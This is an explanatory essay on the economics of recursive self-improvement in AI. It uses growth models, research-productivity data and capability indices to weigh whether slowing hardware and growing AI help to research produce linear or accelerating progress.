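# Slowing hardware and self-improving AI: accelerating or linear technological change

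## Two opposing forces and the curves they can produce

Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether technological progress will accelerate, hold its pace or slow down as artificial intelligence (AI) takes on more of the research that improves AI. Two forces act in opposite directions. The first is that computing power, on which AI depends, has become harder to improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that steady progress has required ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. The second is that AI systems have begun to do part of the work of AI research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists early cases, including a more efficient method for multiplying matrices (the arithmetic at the core of these systems) and code for new AI systems. Each improvement will take longer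 than the one before if the rising difficulty outweighs AI's help, and less time if AI's help outweighs the difficulty. The mathematician I. J. Good had the second case in mind in 1965 when he predicted that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".

AI's part in this is usually called recursive self-improvement, but the term has several meanings. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some writers apply it to any feedback from AI into AI research, some only to feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, and some to research that runs without people. The safest sense is the broadest, in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems. It doesn't specify how fast AI improves or for how long, so it includes a company whose engineers write code a little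 faster with an AI assistant and a company whose gains fade after a year.

### Better chips, more chips, better algorithms

A developer can build a more capable AI model in three ways. It can use chips with better price-performance (more computation per second for each dollar), spend more on chips, or improve its algorithms and training data so that the same performance takes less computation.

Growth in the number of chips is easy to confuse with growth in the power of each chip, because both increase total computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs and results of AI development, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the total computing power of those shipments doubled. The average power per chip therefore rose by a factor of about 1.2. Whether price-performance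 also rose depends on what the newer chips cost.

Cunningham and colleagues measure the contribution of algorithms by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If a new method reaches last year's performance with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. By their figures, the compute needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Broader estimates are higher and very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten-fold a year when all kinds of training are counted, with an 80% range from two-fold to fifty-fold. Much of that gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

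Effective compute is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a developer doubles its spending, its new chips deliver 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and its methods need a third as much computation as before. Its effective compute grows by a factor of 2 × 1.4 × 3, or 8.4. Without the hardware gain, it would still grow by a factor of 6. More expensive chips can therefore slow one factor while effective compute keeps growing, so the hardware trend alone does not determine whether technological change is accelerating or linear. This calculation assumes that a better method saves the same fraction of computation at every scale. Some important methods save far more in large training runs than in small ones, and to that extent algorithms cannot simply replace missing chips.

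### The growth equation

The simplest way to put both forces into one formula is to let the speed of improvement depend on the level already reached:

dA/dt = k·A^E

Here A is the level of technology, for instance algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how much A rises per year. The constant k represents everything from outside the loop, such as staff and chips, and sets the overall speed. The exponent E is the feedback strength, expressed as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. If E is 0.5, a 1% higher A makes the yearly gain about 0.5% larger with the same staff and chips.

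Dividing both sides by A^E and integrating gives, for any E other than 1,

A^(1−E) = A₀^(1−E) + (1−E)·k·t

where A₀ is the starting level and t the time in years. At E = 1 the solution is the familiar exponential, A = A₀·e^(kt). With A₀ and k both set to 1, every path starts out at a gain of one unit a year, and then they part:

| E | Path | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
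| 0 | 1 + t | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 2.25 | 4 | about 12 |
| 1 | e^t | about 2.7 | about 7.4 | about 148 |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | 4 | infinite | – |

At E = 0 the level drops out of the equation. Better technology does nothing for the size of the next gain, and A climbs by one unit every year: linear growth. In percentage terms that is a slowdown, from a rate of 100% a year at the start to 17% at the end of year five. For E between 0 and 1 the yearly gains do get larger, though more slowly than A itself, so the percentage rate still falls (to 29% by year five at E = 0.5). Only at exactly 1 does it stay constant, and economists call this case a knife-edge because the slightest change in E destroys it. Above 1 the percentage rate rises as A rises. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, since it needs no growth in staff, chips or any other outside input.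 The formula then does something odd. With 1 − E negative, its right-hand side shrinks over time and reaches zero at a definite date, here the end of year two, at which point A is infinite. (E can also fall below 0, in which case each yearly gain is smaller than the last.)

Few if any researchers expect a literal infinity. Physical limits would stop the process first. The smooth equation also assumes that every tiny gain feeds back at once, whereas real feedback comes in rounds, which take months for a better way of training models and decades for a successor to the light-based process that prints the most advanced chips. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of a round the generation time and proves that growth can reach infinity only if this length shrinks towards zero fast enough. If E stays at 1.5 but gains feed back only once a year, A grows from 1 to 2, 4.8, 15,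 76 and then 740 over five years. That is far more than the 32 that yearly rounds produce at E = 1, but it is finite. An E above 1 is therefore better read as a forecast that growth will speed up for a while than as a prediction of when an explosion will happen. E can also change. Cunningham and colleagues expect that it could exceed 1 for a time and then drop as some scarce input starts to limit growth.

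The constant k also matters, though people debating whether there will be an explosion tend to overlook it. If AI made all research ten times faster without changing E, the curve would keep its shape, but each year would bring a decade of progress at the old speed, even if growth were linear.

The equation holds outside inputs constant, but AI companies have been adding staff and chips very quickly. If k grows exponentially, A also grows exponentially for any E below 1, and its long-run growth rate is k's growth rate divided by 1 − E. If k doubles every year, A eventually doubles every year at E = 0 and quadruples every year at E = 0.5. Exponential progress is therefore not evidence that E has reached 1, since it may only reflect growth in outside inputs.

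### Where the two forces meet

Both forces affect the exponent, E. In a standard model by the economist Charles Jones (1995), the rate of discovery depends on two numbers. The first, λ, measures how much extra researchers help; it is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. The second, β, measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, E equals 1 − β, and since β is positive, the percentage growth rate must fall.

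Now let AI systems do research as well as people can, on a fixed stock of chips. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The level of technology then feeds back through the size of the workforce as well, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that the exponent becomes

E = 1 + λ − β

For example, if λ is 0.5, growth accelerates when β is 0.25 (E = 1.25), is exponential when β is 0.5, and is linear when β is 1.5. So "AI's help cancels the rising difficulty" can describe two different outcomes. AI keeps the percentage growth rate constant when β equals λ. It keeps only the absolute yearly gain constant when β exceeds λ by 1, which means ideas become harder to find much more quickly.

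The formula assumes that the number of AI researchers grows while their quality stays the same. If they also became more capable, the feedback might be stronger. The formula also assumes that AI can do the whole job and that experiments on scarce chips never delay the work. Either assumption could be wrong, which would weaken the feedback.

### Two meanings of "linear"

When people say that AI progress is or will be linear, they may mean that E = 0, so AI's help exactly offsets the rising difficulty of the next step and the technology improves by the same amount each year with no growth in outside inputs. Or they may mean that performance rises with the logarithm of the inputs, so each tenfold increase in inputs raises performance by the same amount, and exponentially growing inputs produce linear growth in performance.

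Progress in computer chess can be described as either linear or exponential, and nothing about chess makes one description the right one. Programs are rated in Elo, a logarithmic measure of playing strength, and their ratings have risen roughly linearly. Over the same period, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

For general AI systems, the nearest thing to an Elo rating is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI compiles from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. No single test can cover several years of progress, because weak models score near zero on hard tests and strong models score near 100% on easy ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) solved this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by giving every model a capability number and every test a difficulty number. A model's expected score on a test depends on the difference between the two numbers,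 following an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% when they are equal. Since many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, a statistical fit can place all of them on one scale, even those with no test in common. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

The other common measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

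These scales connect. Cunningham and colleagues take from Epoch AI's data a slope of about 6.5 ECI points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, which works out at 4.5 points for a doubling and 15 for a tenfold increase. They then assume that algorithmic efficiency counts for as much as computing power, so that the slope applies to effective compute. As for the time horizon, 5 ECI points corresponded roughly to one doubling when the index came out. Applying both conversions to three record-setting models from Epoch AI's table of scores gives the following, with the last two columns relative to o1-mini:

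| Model | Release | ECI | Implied effective compute | Implied time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | about 8 | about 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | about 53 | about 36 |

The last two columns are calculated rather than measured, and the conversion rates come partly from older models and may have drifted. They still show how much the choice of scale matters. The two steps are nearly equal on the ECI, at 13 points and then 12, but in effective compute the first step adds 7 units and the second adds 45. People who agree about the models will therefore report steady linear progress if they plot the ECI and exponential growth if they plot effective compute.

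The growth equation shows how the two meanings differ. If A is effective compute and the earlier example is converted into ECI points, the path with E = 0 gains 4.5 points in its first year but only 1.2 in its fifth, while the path with E = 1 gains 6.5 points every year. A straight line on the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute, and linear growth in effective compute would appear as ECI gains that shrink each year. A forecaster who cites a straight ECI line to defend "linear progress" has given no evidence for E = 0, because the line would bend if its inputs stopped multiplying.

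A runaway is harder to remove by changing the measure. If a quantity goes to infinity by some date, its logarithm does too, on the same date. The exception is a measure that can become infinite when what it measures only becomes perfect. For example, the average time a machine runs between failures is infinite once the machine never fails, even if its success rate has only risen from 99% to 100%.

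The time horizon resembles that measure. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks of any length, but only of the kind in METR's test, which are mostly routine professional work at a computer. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists learning on the job, learning from few examples and creativity as abilities that could still be missing. The ECI combines more kinds of test into one number, and a model that excels in a narrow field can score low. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall score predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests, which inflates the index. Still, the two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that the capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

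Neither of them isolates skill at AI research, which the feedback loop depends on. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, useful for improving algorithms, from the "broad" ones that raise economic output, and note that narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones did not. A general index could miss the start of this acceleration, or show one in coding and mathematics that never reaches the rest of the economy.

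There are three positions on how these two forces will combine. The first is that the rising cost of better hardware and the growing help from AI roughly cancel, so technology advances by about the same amount each year. The second is that progress will accelerate because AI research will more than make up for slower hardware, since better algorithms can help produce still better ones without new chips. The third, represented by Cunningham and colleagues, is that the outcome depends on a handful of elasticities, which nobody has yet measured well enough to tell which curve the world is on.

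## The case that rising costs cancel self-improvement

In a 2012 blog post, *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that the rising difficulty of research cancels the gains from self-improvement. The "singularity" is the runaway progress that Good's intelligence explosion would bring, and Chollet thinks the history of science shows why it would not happen. The number of scientists doubled roughly every 50 years between 1500 and 1900, then grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. Computing power also grew exponentially, and each discovery gave later researchers better tools. Yet he saw no matching acceleration in results. He judged that physics advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940, and possibly less far. Computers had become about a million times faster since 1960, but most of the best algorithms still dated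 from the 1960s and 1970s.

His explanation is that the first people to enter a field make the large, easy discoveries, after which each major discovery multiplies the effort that the next one takes. If every discovery takes twice the effort of the last, a field that doubles its effort every ten years makes one major discovery per decade, always at the same pace. With constant effort, the wait doubles each time. More generally, if the effort per discovery rises by a factor f each time, the number of discoveries S depends on cumulative effort R roughly as

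S = ln R / ln f

so exponential growth in R produces linear growth in S. This is a gloomier claim than it sounds, because science would slow down as soon as its resources stopped multiplying, and Chollet expects exactly that.

To check that discovery gets harder at an exponential rate, he ran a small simulation with 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another. Each has 100 points of effort and picks the remaining discoveries that add up to the most impact within that limit. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher achieves an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246.

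The running totals (801, 1,111 and 1,357) follow the square root of the number of researchers to within about 2%. Chollet reads these figures as an exponential decline, but an exponential decline shrinks by the same factor every time, and here the first drop is by a factor of 2.6 and the second by 1.3. The totals follow the square root because each researcher takes the discoveries with the most impact per unit of effort. With Chollet's random numbers, halving the minimum impact per unit of effort that researchers accept doubles the total impact and quadruples the total effort. The pattern holds until researchers have spent about a third of the effort that the whole pool of discoveries would take. Up to that point, exponentially growing effort produces exponentially growing impact, at half the rate. So the simulation doesn't produce linear progress, and the claim that difficulty multiplies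 has to rest on the historical record. Chollet admitted that he had not gathered data and asked readers to take the model for what it was worth.

He anticipates the objection that fields are not fixed pools, since the transistor opened up a whole new field of discoveries. He treats such shifts as higher-order discoveries, which also come from a finite pool and whose impact also falls exponentially as researchers look for more of them. Exponentially growing effort would therefore enlarge the supply of ordinary discoveries only linearly. This argument depends on the same premise about difficulty, applied to higher-order discoveries.

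### Why Chollet's self-improving AI stagnates

Chollet next imagines an AI that researches AI and builds every finding into itself. Its first discovery takes a time ΔT and yields an amount of knowledge K, which shortens the search for the next discovery. How much it shortens the search depends on K and on a speed-up factor, f_t. But each discovery is worth less than the one before by a factor f_i, which is greater than 1, so the Nth is worth K/f_i^N. The AI's total knowledge is the sum of these shrinking gains, and a sum of that kind approaches a fixed limit, C. Once the total is close to C, the AI stops getting faster, and each discovery takes about ΔT/(C·f_t). Dividing the value of a discovery by the time it takes gives the rate of progress:

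C·K·f_t / (ΔT·f_i^N)

Everything here is constant except f_i^N, which keeps growing, so the rate falls towards zero. If f_i is 2, the tenth discovery is worth about a thousandth of K and takes as long as the ninth. Chollet adds that the AI could sustain linear progress if its computing resources grew by a factor of about f_i with each discovery, and could progress faster if they grew by more. He also allows that progress might look exponential at first if many big discoveries were still available.

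The stagnation comes from assuming that knowledge adds up to a finite total and that the AI's speed depends only on that total, which limits how fast the AI can get. Chollet finds this limit intuitive if there is only so much to discover about intelligence. That may be so, but the formula doesn't show whether the limit is just above today's AI systems or far beyond them.

Suppose instead that each step doubles algorithmic efficiency. Each doubling takes f_i times as much effort as the last, and each one multiplies the AI's research speed by f_t. The time needed for the Nth doubling is then proportional to

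(f_i / f_t)^N

Each doubling takes longer than the one before if f_i is larger than f_t, much as Chollet expects, and less time if f_t is larger. This is the same condition as in Jones's model, with f_i equal to 2^β and f_t equal to 2^λ. Chollet therefore needs a reason to think that f_i is larger.

Chollet's critics focus on this comparison. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky identifies the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much more ability a system gains by using its ability to improve itself. Yudkowsky, who also published a reply to Chollet in 2017, has long objected to treating human science as a guide. He argues that human brains stayed roughly the same while they improved technology, so steady progress required no coincidence. If the researcher also improves, the pace stays steady only if diminishing returns exactly offset that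 improvement.

That objection is strong against anyone who expects f_t and f_i to balance exactly on a fixed stock of chips and staff, because any excess of f_t over f_i, however small, compounds. It is weaker against Chollet, whose argument doesn't require an exact balance. A self-improving AI slows down across the wide range of values where f_i is above f_t, and outside resources that keep multiplying can turn that slowdown into steady growth.

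Chollet repeated the conclusion in a 2017 essay on the implausibility of an intelligence explosion, and he later added a note to the 2012 post citing a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen as supporting data. In 2026 Asia Times named him among those who hold that intelligence itself has diminishing returns, which is a separate claim from the claim that good ideas become harder to find. Diminishing returns to intelligence would mean a low f_t, while ideas becoming harder to find would mean a high f_i. Either would slow the loop, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

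### The research effort behind Moore's law

Economists have since gathered the kind of data that Chollet's post lacked. The best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb asked how much research each year's progress took. They measured research effort as spending on research and development divided by the wage of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the budget could hire. They defined research productivity as the technology's yearly percentage growth divided by this number.

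The philosopher David Thorstad reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since transistor counts kept doubling at about the same rate, the industry must have been using about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Spread evenly over those 43 years, the decline is about 6.5% a year, which halves productivity about every ten years.

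Chollet's premise therefore has some support. Chip density doubled about 21 times over the period, so each doubling took roughly 14% more research effort than the last. Measured in doublings, progress was linear, with one every two years, while research effort grew exponentially. But the number of transistors on a leading chip also grew exponentially, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022 by Thorstad's figures, even though semiconductors are a textbook case of ideas getting harder to find.

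The people who did this research were human, and their numbers did not rise in step with the chips. This matters a great deal for self-improvement. An eighteen-fold increase is a little over four doublings of research effort, which bought about 21 doublings of density, or five for one. Had the research workforce grown in proportion to chip density, effort would have doubled every two years instead of every ten, and progress would have accelerated sharply. In Jones's terms, β comes out at only about a fifth of λ, so that E = 1 + λ − β lies well above 1. (The same ratio for algorithms is called the return to research: the number of doublings of algorithmic efficiency that one doubling of cumulative research effort buys. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, growth accelerates when this number is above 1.)

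So the eighteen-fold fall, the number sceptics quote most, does not support the claim that rising difficulty would cancel the work of AI researchers. To support that claim, a sceptic must also argue that AI systems cannot fully replace human researchers, or that something other than researchers is scarce. Both arguments are reasonable. Chip designers have long used each generation of computers to design the next, but this did not lead to runaway progress because skilled people, factories and construction time remained scarce. Algorithms may also be harder to improve than chips were. But each of these points needs its own evidence.

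### Exponential computing power and linear scores

The other main evidence concerns how much performance improves with more computing power. According to Thorstad, Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) found that the computing power applied to chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs had grown exponentially, while performance in each had risen only linearly. Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows more slowly than computing capacity. He points out that if the two had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years, which he thinks few readers would accept.

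How much follows depends on the scale of the scores. In the Elo ratings used for chess and Go, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect an average score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Ignoring draws, every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. Suppose that ten times as much computing power adds 200 points. The odds then rise by a factor of about 3.2, and a hundred times the computing power raises them tenfold. Returns are still diminishing, since the odds grow only as the square root of the computing power, but the odds still grow exponentially if the computing power does.

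That defence doesn't apply to everything on the list. Temperature forecast errors are measured in degrees, which are not a logarithmic scale. If each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the error by the same fraction of a degree, the diminishing returns are real, and they matter to anyone who plans around the forecast.

Thorstad foresaw the complaint about metrics and invited his opponents to supply others that show consistent exponential growth. He thought none had done so. METR's time horizon is now an obvious candidate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam notes that the time horizon at 80% success rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to several hours in 2026. The same progress looks like a steady climb on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam considers the time horizon badly misleading, because models manage far shorter tasks in real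 research at OpenAI and Google. The metric does grow exponentially, but it may not measure the ability to do research.

The feedback loop depends on research output. If each five-point gain on an index multiplies the output of AI researchers by more than the difficulty grows, progress can accelerate even though the index rises in a straight line. If each gain only adds a fixed amount of output while the difficulty keeps multiplying, progress slows. We can't tell which case holds from Elo ratings or weather forecasts.

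### Thorstad's argument about the burden of proof

Thorstad uses both bodies of evidence in a broader philosophical argument against the claim that self-improving AI, after reaching human level, will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that AI could reach human level, and he does not try to prove that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He says that supporters of the claim have to show that very fast growth would continue through many rounds of improvement, and he thinks nobody has shown this.

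He illustrates the size of the claim with a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Such growth can continue for a while and then stop. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 extended the curve to an infinite population in 2026. The United Nations projects that population will level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

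Thorstad makes the same complaint about the philosopher David Chalmers, who held that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers argued that Alan Turing was only a little more able than an average person, yet designed something enormously more important, the computer. But this is a single example from a favourable time, when the easy discoveries in computing had yet to be made. It also isn't obvious that Turing was only slightly better than average at design, since many people may have matched his intelligence without being able to do what he did.

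Thorstad expects a slowdown partly because he thinks research is like fishing in a pond. A person first catches the fish that live near the surface and bite easily, then waits longer and longer for the rest. Research in other fields has become less productive in this way. US regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would also slow down, because the difficulty lies in the problem, whoever works on it.

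Thorstad is right about where the difficulty lies, but the outcome also depends on how much research capacity grows. If each discovery adds to the number or speed of the researchers, progress may accelerate even as discoveries get harder to make. Whether it does depends on how fast they get harder, and the figures for drugs, crops and semiconductors come from fields where research capacity did not grow in this way. Thorstad would reply that even a mild decline in productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds, but a mild increase in the number or speed of the researchers compounds too.

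His point about bottlenecks does not depend on that comparison. If nine-tenths of a process becomes arbitrarily fast and the remaining tenth cannot speed up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Improving AI takes minerals, factories, equipment and a great deal of energy, none of which becomes thousands of times more available overnight. Chips are also running into physical limits, as some parts of a transistor are only about ten atoms wide. These obstacles affect hardware most directly. Self-improvement through better algorithms alone does not require new factories, but it still requires chips for experiments. If those experiments are the tenth that cannot speed up, the tenfold limit applies here too.

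Thorstad's case is strongest against the most extreme forecasts. He accepts that research productivity can stay constant or even rise in the early stages, and that falling productivity may not be a serious obstacle to AI that is only modestly beyond today's. Nearly everything he says is compatible with a few years of acceleration followed by a bottleneck, or with a permanent tenfold increase in the speed of research.

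### Estimates from 2026

By 2026 sceptics had data from inside AI companies and could try to estimate the strength of the self-improvement loop. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated that the loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI to keep improving at a speed that few other technologies have matched, and eventually to improve itself without human help. But he doubts that even full automation would lead to runaway improvement without a major conceptual breakthrough.

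A self-improvement loop sustains itself if each improvement leads to another of the same size. In a loop five to ten times too weak, each improvement would lead to another only 10 to 20% as large. If human researchers make AI 10% better, the better AI would add another 1 to 2%, which would lead to another 0.1 to 0.4%, with each gain smaller than the last. These further gains would total only 11 to 25% of the original gain. This calculation is simpler than Naam's own model, whose calibration he calls tentative.

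One of his observations helps explain how the loop could be so weak. OpenAI's staff came to use 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per researcher, yet experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. On those figures, each doubling of token use went with about 7% more experiments, an elasticity of roughly 0.1. If better algorithms fed back into research only through this channel, one doubling of research effort would have to produce about ten doublings of algorithmic efficiency for the loop to sustain itself. Even the semiconductor industry got only about five during the long run of Moore's law. This is the best answer to the objection that AI can multiply its own workforce, because more AI workers may not produce much more research.

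Still, the comparison comes from a period when people directed the work and experiments competed for limited chips. Some of the extra tokens may have gone into designing better experiments, which wouldn't show up in a count of experiments. An elasticity measured with people in charge is also weak evidence of what would happen once AI systems could run the whole process, which is when any explosion would begin. Naam says that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that better data are needed.

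In a follow-up post, Naam turned to the hope that millions of AI researchers working in parallel could make up for rising difficulty. He distinguishes several kinds of diminishing returns. When output grows as a power of the input, the exponent decides how much a doubling costs:

| Exponent | Input needed to double the output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times |

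Logarithmic returns are worse, because every tenfold increase in input yields only the same gain. Naam reads the clearest evidence on large teams of AI agents as pointing to logarithmic returns, or something weaker, for solving harder problems as opposed to solving many problems quickly. If so, no self-sustaining loop is possible so long as each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last. After N doublings there are 2^N times as many AI researchers, but their combined output has grown only in proportion to N, while the effort required has grown exponentially. *Lossy self-improvement* describes a similar friction, in which repetition and waste increase as a developer applies more agents and computing power to a problem.

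The disagreement with those who expect an explosion is therefore very large. Naam notes that a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, before any allowance for rising difficulty. The experiments he relies on have a weakness too, because they test today's agents on set problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Naam replies that we know how many agents were at work but not what the additional ones contributed. That is fair, but it also means that the episode isn't evidence for his view.

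Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (GovAI, October 2026) reaches a different result. It fitted a model to recent AI progress and found self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations with chips and staff held fixed. The largest source of uncertainty was how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient. One calculation puts the loop at a fifth or a tenth of the required strength and another gives close to even odds, so the data are too limited to support much confidence in either.

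In their November 2026 post "Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?", the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas examined the costs of AI progress. According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they find that progress has accelerated but that each unit has cost more than the last. They also estimate an economic model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam reports that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, though Garicano and Imas's analysis leaves open how much of it came from AI.

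If the unit of progress is logarithmic, the cost per unit should rise under almost any theory. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, each additional point takes about 17% more effective compute, based on the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use. Each point therefore costs more than the last, even on the way to an explosion, unless prices and algorithms improve fast enough to offset the increase. The estimate that ideas are getting harder to find is more informative because it means β is above zero, but the question for AI researchers is still whether β exceeds λ.

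Their analysis weakens some of the evidence on the other side, because if growing budgets account for most of the recent acceleration, the acceleration is only weak evidence of self-improvement. METR, which had access to internal data at Anthropic, reached a different view of that company. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration there. Anthropic withheld part of that evidence from publication, so outsiders cannot yet check which account is closer to the truth.

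## The case that AI research will outrun slower hardware

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Good left the next step implicit, which is that the better machine and its successors can repeat the process. The argument doesn't depend on chips getting cheaper. But Good didn't say how much better each machine would be or how long it would take to build. Chollet's self-improving AI also designs one improvement after another, and it stagnates. Those who expect acceleration therefore need a reason to think that the steps get quicker.

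### Engineers who use computers and researchers who run on them

Chip engineers have long designed new chips on older computers, so Moore's law is arguably already recursive. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) responds with the analogy of a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys one bond that pays him $500 a year. He has used his earnings to raise his earnings, but his total still grows linearly. It grows exponentially only if he keeps reinvesting what he gets. Yudkowsky tests the strength of a loop by imagining extra money added to it and looking at how later income changes.

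He then tried the test on Intel. Suppose its engineers in 2008 had only computers from 1998, or had computers from 2018 that were sealed so the engineers couldn't learn from their design. Yudkowsky guessed that the next doubling would take 19 months with the older computers and 17 with the newer ones, compared with the usual 18, because computing speed wasn't what held the engineers back. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on ten-year-old machines. Yudkowsky, who had never worked at Intel, replied that the company would link many old machines together and barely notice the cost. Neither he nor the commenter had figures. The eighteen-fold rise in semiconductor research effort fits Yudkowsky's view, since the industry still needed many more people even though computers had become vastly faster.

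The result changes if the researchers themselves run on the chips. Suppose that chip speed doubles with every 18 months of the researchers' own time. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months on the calendar and the one after that four and a half. All the doublings fit into three years. If y is the researchers' own time and t is calendar time, then in suitable units

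dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

and y goes to infinity at the date C. Chips from six doublings ahead would make this civilisation's progress 64 times faster, while they would hardly help Intel's human engineers.

Yudkowsky's version leaves out the growing difficulty of research, but including it changes the result little. Historically, each doubling of chip density took about 14% more effort than the last. If that continued, each wait would be 57% as long as the one before instead of 50%, and all the doublings would take three and a half years instead of three.

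The bigger problem is that Yudkowsky had to suppose that everything besides thinking, including the factories, the robots and the whole economy, sped up along with the chips. He said plainly that this would not happen. In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson called the model extremely stark and noted that many loops in which each factor helps the next do not accelerate. Yudkowsky agreed that most of them don't.

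### A loop through software

Better algorithms don't require new factories. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note that a developer can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. AI systems could therefore improve their own software many times before the next chip factory opens.

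Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, tests this idea by holding hardware fixed. Their scenario starts when AI can replace any research worker at a leading AI company whose job could be done remotely. From then on, the company gets no more chips and can improve only its software, which includes algorithms, training data and the programs that let a model use tools or work in several steps. If progress still speeds up, slower hardware progress cannot prevent acceleration.

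Research would get faster at once, because training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips used to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, and that this number would reach many millions within a few years. Chan and colleagues make a similar estimate for OpenAI, which has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a tenfold uncertainty either way, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ.

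Such numbers depend on expert-level AI needing no more compute to run than today's models. Eth and Davidson warn that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, at least until better algorithms reduced the compute needed. As a rough guess, they expect the doubling time of AI efficiency to fall from about six months to one or two months.

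A one-time jump of this kind doesn't determine whether progress then speeds up or slows down. Eth and Davidson illustrate both outcomes with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling requires six papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the doublings instead require 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if that pattern continues, an unlimited number of doublings would in theory fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling requires less than twice as many papers as the last.

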